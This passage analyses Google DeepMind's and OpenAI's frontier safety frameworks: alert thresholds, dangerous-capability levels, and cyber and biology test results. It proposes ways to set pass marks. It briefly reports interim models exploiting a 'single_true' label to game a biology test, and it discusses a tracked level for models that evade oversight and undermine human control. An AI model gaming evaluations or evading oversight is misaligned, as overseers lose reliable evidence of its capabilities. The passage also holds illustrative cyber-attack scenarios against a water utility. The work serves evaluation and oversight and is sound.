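Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold, in spring 2025. Under version 2.0, a model reached the relevant CCL if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. This was a demanding standard, because any part of an attack that the model can't help with keeps its full cost. If a model did 80% of the work at no cost, the attack would still cost a fifth as much as before. The model would have to do at least 90% of the work to reach the CCL.

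Google DeepMind used about 50 challenges from an outside vendor as a proxy. In each one, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of information. The challenges cover four skills: scouting a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Twelve are hard, meaning they would suit an experienced security professional, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four of these. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold, and that a revised version might reach the CCL "in the next few months".

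In August the company tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a variant that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, and it was still past the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that it also solved four of the twelve challenges, although the company had meanwhile made a few in the full set more realistic and therefore harder.

Gemini 3 Pro scored eleven out of twelve and the Gemini 2.5 models scored six, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November. The company did not explain why the Gemini 2.5 score had risen from four. The number of attempts may be part of the reason, since a model gets credit for a challenge if it succeeds even once. In August the company counted 50 attempts at each challenge for each version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in November it counted 100 for the model.

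The rise from six to eleven isn't a clean comparison either, as the company acknowledged. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but it could take more steps in each attempt and had extra tools, including web search. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better elicitation. Google DeepMind said it cared more about measuring its newest models accurately than keeping the tests the same. It also took the cautious approach of counting two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro had solved by unintended shortcuts, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

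Google DeepMind had expected these challenges to become too easy for its models, so it worked with the same vendor on 13 harder ones. Each of the old challenges tests a single bottleneck, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The new ones simulate whole attacks, in which a model might have to scout a network, exploit one flaw, map the systems behind it and then exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro did not complete any of the 13 from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

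### Where the cyber alert might lie

The cyber alert threshold could be a minimum number of the twelve hard challenges solved. If so, it was at most four in May 2025, because Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert by solving four. Gemini 2.0 had presumably scored below the threshold, since Google DeepMind said that testing Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL.

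The November report makes this harder to believe. After describing the jump from six to eleven, Google DeepMind wrote, "This takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold," which on its own suggests a pass mark between seven and eleven. Elsewhere, it wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had originally reached an alert threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro "continues" to meet one. Three explanations fit the published results. The first statement may have been loosely worded. Google may have raised the pass mark when it revised the framework in September, so that the two generations crossed different thresholds. Or there may never have been a pass mark on the hard challenges. The medium challenges, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved, might have counted too, or experts might have made an overall judgment from all the results.

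The cyber CCL itself had also changed. In September 2025 Google gave it its current definition, which is based on added expected harm and no longer includes the tenfold cost reduction or the comparison with the AI tools of 2024. The alert for Gemini 3 Pro therefore applied to a differently defined level, although Google reported it as the continuation of an existing alert.

Readers can be more confident that the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL was large. Models that solved four, six and eleven of the hard challenges had all passed the alert threshold, but Google DeepMind judged that none had reached the CCL. The gap was therefore wider than the hard challenges could measure, which fits "significantly below" better than "marginally earlier". Such a wide gap also makes the label "alert threshold met" uninformative, because it covers both a model that fails most professional-level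 tasks and one that solves nearly all of them. Perie's source found the same fault in names like "approaching the standard".

Gemini 3 Pro's 13 failures can prove little statistically about whether it fell short of the CCL. The tests also required the model to do everything itself, whereas the CCL concerns uplift, where a person does part of the work. A model that scouted each network and got in, but always got stuck at the second flaw, would score zero out of 13, yet it could save a skilled attacker days of work. Google DeepMind made a similar point in May 2025 about an older set of break-in tests. It wrote that poor results on those tests could rule out fully automated attacks but not uplift, because people might still get help with stages that the tests didn't cover.

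The company has a partial answer. The new challenges cover more kinds of attack than the old ones, and security experts review the results before deciding whether a model has reached the CCL, so a score of zero out of 13 doesn't settle the question automatically. The experts can also compare the results with earlier Google DeepMind research, which divided more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years into seven phases each and asked specialists what each phase cost and how much of it AI might foreseeably automate. If the company published those cost estimates and stage-by-stage results on the 13 challenges, an outsider could check whether the model fell well short of the CCL. The November report contains neither, although the company said it hoped to publish more about the new challenges.

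The design of the two sets of challenges still gives a rough idea of the two borderline models. A model at the lower threshold can solve some individual problems that would occupy a professional. A model at the upper threshold can presumably combine such solutions into an attack, or help a person do so. Google DeepMind did not describe the models this way, and the description would need much more detail to be useful, but it is more informative than "sufficient uplift".

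### A CBRN alert that went off and then stopped

In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind therefore said it was confident that models developed before the next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach the CCL. By August, Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold, and the company could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL.

An alert is supposed to come at least one round of testing before a model reaches the CCL. With Deep Think, Google DeepMind learned at the same time that the model had reached the alert threshold and that it might have reached the CCL. The company had run a full set of tests because the model seemed exceptionally different from earlier Gemini 2.5 models, so an extra check for sudden jumps provided the protection that the safety margin was meant to provide. Google DeepMind later concluded that Deep Think had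 not reached the CCL. If that is right, the margin was large enough, but nobody could have known so at the time.

Google DeepMind declared the alert mainly because of the model's general ability and experts' judgement of how much it would help an attacker, rather than because of a score. In a red-teaming exercise, eight of the company's own experts and seven from outside played an attacker with few resources and sought the model's help at every stage of particular attacks. They then estimated how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web search at some stages. Outside testers found the model sometimes helpful in specific, practical ways, but also prone to mistakes that only an expert would notice.

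For cases like Deep Think's, Google DeepMind uses the label "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adjusts its safeguards accordingly, much as Anthropic did under version 2 of its policy. The label means that a model may already have reached the CCL, whereas an alert means that it may do so soon. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was at the alert stage for cyber attacks, but the company was prepared to rule out that it had reached the CCL.

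For CBRN weapons, Gemini 3 Pro was not close in either sense. Google DeepMind reported that the model had not reached the alert threshold "under the updated FSF", which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Judging by multiple-choice biology tests, though, Gemini 3 Pro was at least as knowledgeable as Deep Think, which had reached the alert threshold.

The definition of the CCL had changed in between. Under version 2.0, a model reached the CCL if it gave an attacker with few resources significant help with scientific procedures, and so substantially increased their ability to cause a "mass casualty event". Under version 3.0, the model has to give attackers with low to medium resources enough help in certain scenarios to add expected harm "at severe scale". The new definition covers more attackers, which should make the CCL easier to reach, but it also requires the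 help to increase expected harm, which could make it much harder.

In August, the experts' estimates of time saved were part of the case for the alert. In November, Google DeepMind again found that its model, now Gemini 3 Pro, saved people time, but decided that this was not enough to add expected harm at severe scale. The model's answers were mostly accurate, but contained little that people couldn't find online and lacked the detail an attacker would need. The outside testers for chemical and biological risks similarly thought that the model might save time for people with technical training, but was of little use to others and sometimes hindered them.

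A good argument for recalibrating is that an alert that measures knowledge would go off too early and stay on for every later model. As with Anthropic's biology tests, a high score doesn't show that a model could help anyone make a weapon. Google DeepMind had also begun to consider evidence closer to the real harm, including preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. In the trial, novices attempted a physical laboratory task, some with the help of language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others with only the internet.

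The company moved the alert threshold shortly after a model had crossed it, and published too little for anyone else to judge the change. Assessing Deep Think again under the new definition would help explain why its result differed from Gemini 3 Pro's. If Deep Think also fell below the threshold, the new definition would account for most of the difference, but if it stayed above, Gemini 3 Pro must give attackers less help. The November report says that "subsequent analysis" found Deep Think had not reached the CCL, but it doesn't say which definition the analysts used or whether they would still have declared the alert.

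### The model cards of 2026

In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reported that the new model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and that it, too, had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. This time the company did not say how many challenges the model solved. It also reported that, after accounting for the cost of computing, the model performed considerably worse in Deep Think mode than without it.

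Google DeepMind placed both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, but described the newer model as more capable. Gemini 3 Pro had given "accurate and occasionally actionable information", while Gemini 3.1 Pro could give "highly accurate and actionable information". The newer model stayed below the threshold because its information on the critical stages of an attack was not new, complete or detailed enough. This is the closest Google DeepMind has come to describing a borderline model in this area, but the company does not say how much of the missing detail would trigger the alert.

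The February card also contains a clue about the alert threshold for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind tests for this by comparing people who discuss a topic with a model and people who read flashcards about it. Compared with flashcards, Gemini 3.1 Pro multiplied the odds that someone would change their beliefs by at most 3.6. For example, if flashcards changed the minds of 20% of readers, the model would change the minds of about 47% of the people who talked to it. Since the model did not reach the alert threshold, any pass mark based on this figure alone must be higher than 3.6.

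By July the company was publishing even less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) relies on the February results because the company saw no meaningful new capabilities in the areas its framework covers. The exception was cyber, where Google DeepMind ran additional tests because earlier models in the series had reached the alert threshold. It reported only that Gemini 3.6 Flash was below the CCL.

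In May 2025, Google DeepMind thought a model might reach the cyber CCL within a few months. Fourteen months later, it judged that Gemini 3.6 Flash had not reached it. This doesn't make the alert a false alarm, because the company had said only that a model might reach the level, and it had since changed the level's definition. The alert led to extra testing of later models, as an early warning should, but it could not show how much closer each of them had come to the CCL.

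### Do tracked capability levels mean "nearly there"?

In version 3.1, Google introduced a second kind of level, the tracked capability level (TCL), for risks of harm that is "significant but not severe", and defined two of them. A model reaches the first if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a CBRN attack on that scale. The second concerns models that might escape human control. A model reaches it if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control.

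Reaching the CBRN TCL is partly a sign that a model is close to the CCL. Both levels involve the same attackers and the same sort of scenario, but the TCL involves less harm, so one would expect a model to reach it first. However, an alert threshold depends on how soon a model might reach the CCL, while a TCL depends on how much harm a model could do now. Faster AI progress would therefore give Google a reason to lower its CBRN alert threshold, but not to move the TCL. A model could also reach the TCL while still far from the CCL, for example if it gave real help with a crude chemical attack but none with a contagious disease.

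Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs. It will also use early-warning tests to see how close a model is to a TCL, but it has not set an alert threshold for those tests. This matters most for the second TCL, which is worded almost identically to an earlier, experimental CCL. As recently as February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold for that CCL. By turning the CCL into a TCL, Google seems to have removed the alert. The loss may be small, because a model reaches this TCL as soon as Google cannot rule out the danger, so the level already builds in some caution. Anthropic's sabotage threshold works similarly.

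Several models have passed the alert threshold for cyber, but that domain has no TCL, so a model can go from solving a third of the hard challenges to solving almost all of them without reaching any named level.

The framework also doesn't make clear where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Its glossary defines neither word, so a reader can't tell whether an attack that killed 50 people would belong to the TCL or the CCL. The "mass casualty event" of version 2.0 was vague too, but it at least implied many deaths. Google could argue that any figure would be misleading, since Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little history to go on. It has also kept the details of its CBRN scenarios secret to avoid helping attackers. These are good reasons not to publish the scenarios, but weaker reasons to withhold an order of magnitude, which Anthropic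 gave when it tied CB-2 to harm on the scale of COVID-19.

The distinction has had little visible effect so far. Google DeepMind's July 2026 card, published three months after Google introduced TCLs, reports only on CCLs. Readers therefore don't know whether any Gemini model has reached the CBRN TCL, and the description of Gemini 3.1 Pro gives them some reason to wonder whether one has.

### The six questions, put to the cyber alert

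The answers below apply to two occasions, when Gemini 2.5 Pro first reached the alert threshold and when Gemini 3 Pro reached it half a year later.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which capability? | Help with high-impact attacks, through four skills | The same |
| Whose use, and against what baseline? | Fairly well-resourced attackers, compared with attackers who have the AI tools of 2024 | Attackers of no stated kind, compared with a world without generative AI |
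| Under what test conditions? | Simulated break-ins at three levels of difficulty | One success in 75 attempts, with coding tools and web search |
| At what score or judgement? | Not published; four of twelve was enough, if the hard challenges alone decide | Not published; eleven of twelve was enough |
| How far below the level? | "Significantly below" | A "safety buffer", with no figure |
| Who decides? | Not stated for the alert; an internal council decides on release | Not stated for the alert; security experts judge whether the model has reached the CCL |

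Google DeepMind's answer to the third question improved over those six months. Another laboratory could roughly reproduce the November 2025 conditions, but it would not know how many solved challenges should set off an alert. The case for keeping that number secret is weaker than the case for withholding Anthropic's list of CBRN capabilities, since it is hard to see how a hacker could use it, especially when Google DeepMind has already published its models' scores. Publishing the number would also make it obvious if the company later changed it.

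## OpenAI: indicator results below the High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's framework has two dangerous-capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI publishes pass marks for its biology tests, but it has no separately named warning level like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. Instead, it uses test scores that suggest a model may already have reached High or Critical. A group of senior staff then judges whether it has, and they have often applied the level as a precaution before the evidence was complete.

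### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, divides tests into scalable evaluations and deep dives. Scalable evaluations are automated tests that measure proxies for a capability, and OpenAI runs them on every model the framework covers. It wanted tests it could repeat quickly because it was releasing better models more often. Each scalable evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score "pre-determined to indicate that a deployment may have reached a capability threshold". Deep dives are slower and gather further evidence to check the automated results. They can include experts probing the model, tests by outside organisations and trials in a real laboratory.

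Before a release, staff compile the automated results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached a capability level or ask for a deep dive. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. A score above its threshold doesn't by itself establish that the model has reached High, because the group also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were.

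Google sets its alert thresholds below a level, but OpenAI's indicative thresholds are estimates of the level itself. In the water-plant example, OpenAI's threshold would be ten break-ins and Google's would be six. OpenAI does promise to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and its advisory group may order a deep dive on a model that seems to be nearing Critical. But OpenAI sets no score that would trigger either step, so early warning depends on a forecast.

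OpenAI wants its tests to have both high precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and high recall, the share of dangerous models that set off an alarm. Suppose that four out of twenty models have reached High. A low cutoff might flag those four and four others, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. A higher cutoff might flag only three models, all of them High, which raises precision to 100% but lowers recall to 75%. Anyone who mainly wanted early warning would choose the low cutoff. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would give up precision or recall, but its decisions since 2025 suggest it would rather have false alarms than miss dangerous models.

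### What the two levels require

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google's framework gives no comparable scale. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, while a model at the Critical threshold creates a meaningful risk of severe harm by a route with no precedent.

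| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
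| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

The High level for self-improvement is partly an early warning for the Critical level. OpenAI calls it an "earlier milestone", by which the company must have made significant progress on the safeguards required at Critical.

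A model can reach Critical for self-improvement in two ways, which OpenAI labels a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a superhuman "research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace would also have to last several months, so OpenAI might go through three or more generations of models before it could confirm the result.

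### The level that OpenAI removed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A model was Medium for CBRN weapons if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help with creating a known threat. It was High if it could do the same for someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course. The definition of Medium therefore described a model below High fairly clearly, as useful to experts but not yet to novices.

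OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels in 2025 because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This was fair, since a model that moved from Low to Medium did not need stronger safeguards before release. But it left the framework without any description of a model below High.

OpenAI kept using the description in its system cards for a while. In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025), the first under the new framework, OpenAI wrote that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which is roughly the old definition of Medium. It considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, but thought the capability might be a "leading indicator" of later developments.

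Medium would have been a poor early warning anyway, because it covered both a model that had just become useful to experts and one that was about to become useful to novices, and only the second is close to High. In school-testing terms, Medium was a range descriptor for a wide level, and OpenAI still needed other words to describe a model near the top of that level.

### "On the cusp"

In early 2025, OpenAI said in its system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It repeated the warning in the April card and said it expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

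This was a clear early warning, but OpenAI stated no pass mark for it. In the April card, OpenAI compares the models with human experts on several tests but doesn't say which comparison should be decisive. All the models, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score on a test of virology troubleshooting. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down, nearly all of them beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with PhDs. But none beat 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

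The models did worst on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures. Only a version of o3 with web browsing and without the usual refusals scored above the experts' median of 42%, and none reached 54%. Someone who looked only at the virology test might have thought the models had reached High, while someone who looked only at ProtocolQA might have thought them well short of it. The advisory group decided the models had not reached High.

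The cyber results in the same card give a better picture of a model below the level. OpenAI built a simulated network like that of a small online shop and had the models try to steal sensitive data from it. It gave them only the goal in one set of trials, a rough plan in another, and part of the solution code in a third. Both o3 and o4-mini failed with the goal alone and with the plan, but succeeded fairly reliably with the code. OpenAI also recorded how far into the attack they got each time, so readers can see where the models got stuck and how much help they needed to continue. This is roughly the information a target descriptor should contain.

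An outside security firm, Pattern Labs, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that the model would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI wrote that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges, but o3 had solved 59% of those when given 12 attempts at each, and OpenAI again did not say what share would have been sufficient.

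### High as a precaution

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer by itself, as High in biology. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model it treated as High in cyber. OpenAI described both decisions as precautions and said it had no definitive evidence that either model had reached the High threshold. Anthropic had reasoned the same way when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

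This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it makes "High" harder to interpret because the label now covers both models that have reached the level and models that might have. Google could report these two cases differently under its framework.

In September 2026, OpenAI was still treating its models as High in biology on this basis, and by then it had published pass marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four automated tests of laboratory skill. The last column of the table counts refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating a model whose safety training leads it to decline some questions.

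| Test | Pass mark | Source of the pass mark | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Roughly the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | The 80th percentile of 19 experts | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | The 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

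Astra passed three of the four tests when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, and added that laboratory studies with real people might change this conclusion. It did not say how many tests a model has to pass.

The count of three also depends on how refusals are scored and which tests are included. The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions and a pass mark of 48. Astra passed only because refusals added the equivalent of 16 correct answers to the 38 it earned from its own answers. OpenAI also thinks that this test and TroubleshootingBench may have become too easy to be informative, and is considering retiring both. If it had already retired them, Astra would have passed one test out of two.

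OpenAI set the pass mark at the 80th percentile of experts on the other three tests, but on the tacit-knowledge test it used the experts' collective answers. The 80th percentile on that test was 63%. With that pass mark, nearly all the models in the April 2025 card would already have passed, and Astra would have passed without any credit for refusals.

OpenAI described the 54% expert score on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score in 2025 and as their 80th percentile in 2026. These are different measures, though they could coincide. The best o3 result in 2025 and Astra's adjusted score 17 months later both fall between 42% and 54%. Either models have barely improved at correcting published procedures or the test no longer detects the improvement.

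### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI also tested whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold in biology, using four tests of skills related to biological design. In one, the model receives measurements for 5,000 variants of a virus shell and predicts the ranking of 1,100 others by how well they package genetic material. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a simple method based on an openly available model scores 0.288. OpenAI set the pass mark at 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra missed the pass marks on the other three tests by more.

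These figures show how far Astra was from each pass mark, but not how far it was from being able to help an expert develop a new pathogen. OpenAI calls the pass marks preliminary and bases three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. All four tests also concern design. A model can reach Critical by making a known biological threat from start to finish without human intervention, and low scores on these tests can't rule that out because it doesn't require designing anything new.

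For cyber, by contrast, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had decided this the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. It published no scores or pass mark.

Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated the model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to write attacks that use known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and found and used two previously unreported flaws while doing so. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of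 a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI again stated no pass mark in the announcement, but one would have added little here. A perfect score on ExploitBench shows only that the test is too easy for the model. Breaking out of a real browser is a large part of the dangerous capability itself, so readers don't have to rely on a proxy.

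A model reaches Critical in cyber if it meets either of two conditions, and OpenAI did not say which one Astra had met. Its summary of Astra's abilities resembles the first condition, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems "without human intervention". The published evidence falls short of that. OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system, and it said that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which leaves room for guidance at some steps. The second condition is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The browser attack may have met it, but OpenAI did not say how much direction its experts gave. OpenAI may well have had stronger evidence that it could not publish safely, since details of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

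OpenAI later gave a second model the same rating. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said in November that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The model had also helped them develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These results are more impressive, but the model again achieved them with researchers involved.

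### No successor yet

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update its rules before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" the framework. It designated Astra Critical two weeks later, but does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by the end of November.

Two other OpenAI documents are related to the Preparedness Framework but do not replace it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing to train an advanced model. OpenAI said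 it was still working on a framework to formalize those practices.

In November, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies should share capability thresholds based on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it its closest approximation to a model's IQ. A shared number would make companies easier to compare, but perplexity alone, like METR's general capability threshold, would reveal very little about what a model near the threshold could do.

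### Should the advisory group decide?

The main reason to leave the decision to people is that tests go wrong in ways a fixed rule can't anticipate. In a biology test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of OpenAI's models inferred that there was only one from a label in the test's software that contained the words "single_true". A fixed rule would have treated their scores as valid. It would also have had to specify how to count refusals before anyone knew how often Astra would refuse.

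OpenAI's published decisions have also tended to be cautious. It treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it could have demanded more proof, and it announced its doubts about Astra within a day of forming them.

But the framework doesn't require this caution. The advisory group could have looked at the same biology results for Astra, set aside the two tests that may be too easy, noted that the other two gave conflicting results, and concluded that the model was below High. That would have been a weaker reading of the evidence, but it would not obviously have broken a rule. The framework also doesn't oblige the group to order a deep dive when a score is above an indicative threshold.

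The group isn't independent either. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The people with the most authority over a borderline case are also responsible for the company's commercial success, and a High or Critical rating can delay a release.

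In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critic judged the second framework clearly better than the first but "underspecified", and was moderately worried about its thresholds, especially for cyber. The commentary came out before OpenAI had treated any model as High under the new rules, and the later cyber decisions show that the worry was justified. The criticism is now less fair for biology, since outsiders can check Astra's scores against published pass marks, as the table above does. But they can't check how the group got from those scores to its conclusion. OpenAI could keep the group's discretion and still publish, with each decision, which results would have changed it.

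OpenAI also needs to publish its pass marks earlier. It says it sets them in advance, but it published the pass marks for the three new tests of Critical biology in the same document as Astra's scores, so readers can't verify which came first.

### One biology test, question by question

TroubleshootingBench is one of the better-documented indicators. Scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then added three questions to each about a realistic mistake and the failed result. The answers below describe the test as OpenAI used it for Astra.

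| Question | TroubleshootingBench, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which capability? | Finding and correcting mistakes in laboratory work that depends on hands-on knowledge |
| Whose use, and against what baseline? | High concerns novices with the tools of 2021; the test compares the model alone with scientists who have PhDs |
| Under what test conditions? | 156 short-answer questions on procedures that are not available online, with refusals counted as correct |
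| At what score or judgement? | 36.4%, but the advisory group also weighs other evidence |
| How far below the level? | No intended margin; a model that passes may already have reached High |
| Who decides? | The advisory group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision |

OpenAI answers the fourth question more precisely than Google does for its cyber alert, though the decimal place in its 36.4% pass mark is a little misleading. The pass mark is the 80th percentile of twelve experts' scores, which lies between the third- and fourth-best, so one expert's unusually high or low score could move it by several points.

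The gap is larger for the second question. A model that passes can diagnose a failed experiment from a written account better than most of the experts could. But a novice may not be able to write that account, because noticing what went wrong and describing it accurately are laboratory skills. A model that reaches the pass mark could therefore advise a competent scientist but may not be able to help a novice, which is what the level the mark stands for is about.

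## Writing the missing description and setting the pass mark

OpenAI has published pass marks for its biology tests without describing the model that only just reaches them. For its cyber alert, Google DeepMind has published neither a pass mark nor a description. In school testing, Zieky and Perie explain, educators finish describing what a pupil at each level can do before a panel of judges starts work on the scores. The same order suits an early-warning threshold, because judges can't say how many tasks a borderline model would complete until they agree on what that model is like.

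### A description of a model near OpenAI's High level

OpenAI sets no separate warning below its High level for cyber attacks. A model can reach that level by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A developer that wanted such a warning could start from a description like the one below. It is only an illustration, and security specialists would have to correct it before anyone relied on it.

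> The user belongs to a small criminal group, has ordinary computing skills and can follow instructions, but cannot repair an attack that fails. The user names the target, a regional water company that keeps most of its software up to date and has one person watching for intruders. The model then works for up to eight hours with a command line, standard hacking programs and web search. On a single attempt, the model usually finds a machine with a publicly known flaw and gets into the office network. More often than not, it goes on to steal passwords and take over other office computers. It occasionally crosses from the office network to the machines that control the pumps, nearly always after the user has told it which computer links the two. The model does not find flaws that nobody has reported. If the company notices the intrusion and shuts the model out, it does not get back in. "Usually"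 means at least eight attempts in ten, and "occasionally" means one to three in ten.

A description of a model that only just reaches High would keep the same user, target and tools. That model would usually reach the pump controls without help, and would find another way in after the company had shut it out. The two models therefore differ in two skills, finding a route between networks and recovering from discovery, and a developer can design tasks for each. OpenAI showed with its simulated online shop in 2025 that this evidence is practical to collect.

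A vague description doesn't help the judges, but real test-takers will almost always contradict a detailed one, according to Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, a guide for the US National Council on Measurement in Education. This happens because the total score decides a test-taker's level, so some will have skills from the level above and lack skills from their own. A model that found an unreported flaw but couldn't steal a password would contradict the illustration in the same way. The developer should therefore say which sentence of the description matters most. In this case it is the one about crossing to the pump controls, since a group that can't reach the pumps can't shut down the plant. The other sentences help the judges picture the same model.

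### METR's template gives scores instead

METR's template for a safety framework represents the two borderline models only as numbers. A developer that followed it would publish "early warning thresholds", the benchmark scores below which it is confident that a model has not reached a dangerous level, and "hazardous capability indicators", its best estimates of how a model at that level would score. In the water-plant example, the threshold is six and the indicator is ten.

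The template also has a table of tests that take little effort to run. One test in the cyber row, eyeballvul, measures how well a model finds security flaws in software. METR leaves its threshold blank and gives two reference scores, 14.1% for Claude 3 Opus and 13.1% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developer has to fill in a threshold significantly below the scores of such models and of human experts. If its model reaches the threshold on any one test in the table, a much fuller round of evaluation begins.

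Outsiders can check a model against a score without arguing about what "occasionally" means. But they can't tell from a mark such as "eyeballvul: 10%", any more than from "six of twelve", whether a model could get a criminal group into an office network. A template is expected to have blanks, but METR offers little guidance on filling them beyond erring on the side of safety.

### Five ways to set a pass mark

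OpenAI takes three of its biology pass marks from the 80th percentile of a group of experts. School testers call this kind of mark norm-referenced, because it depends on how a particular group performed. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek reports that "absolute" methods had displaced such marks by the 1970s. In these methods, judges decide what performance is good enough, regardless of who else took the test. An expert percentile is easy to set and explain, but a model might be dangerous well before it beats most experts, or still harmless after it does. The table compares the five absolute methods most relevant here.

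| Method | What the judges do | Where the pass mark falls | Usable before any model reaches the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff | Estimate a borderline candidate's chance of completing each task | At the sum of the estimates | Yes |
| Bookmark | Go through the tasks from easiest to hardest and stop where a borderline candidate's chance falls below about two in three | At the total score that such a candidate would expect | Yes, if earlier results show how hard each task is |
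| Borderline group | Pick out real candidates who are on the border | At the group's median score | No |
| Contrasting groups | Sort real candidates into competent and not competent | At the score where half of the candidates are competent | No |
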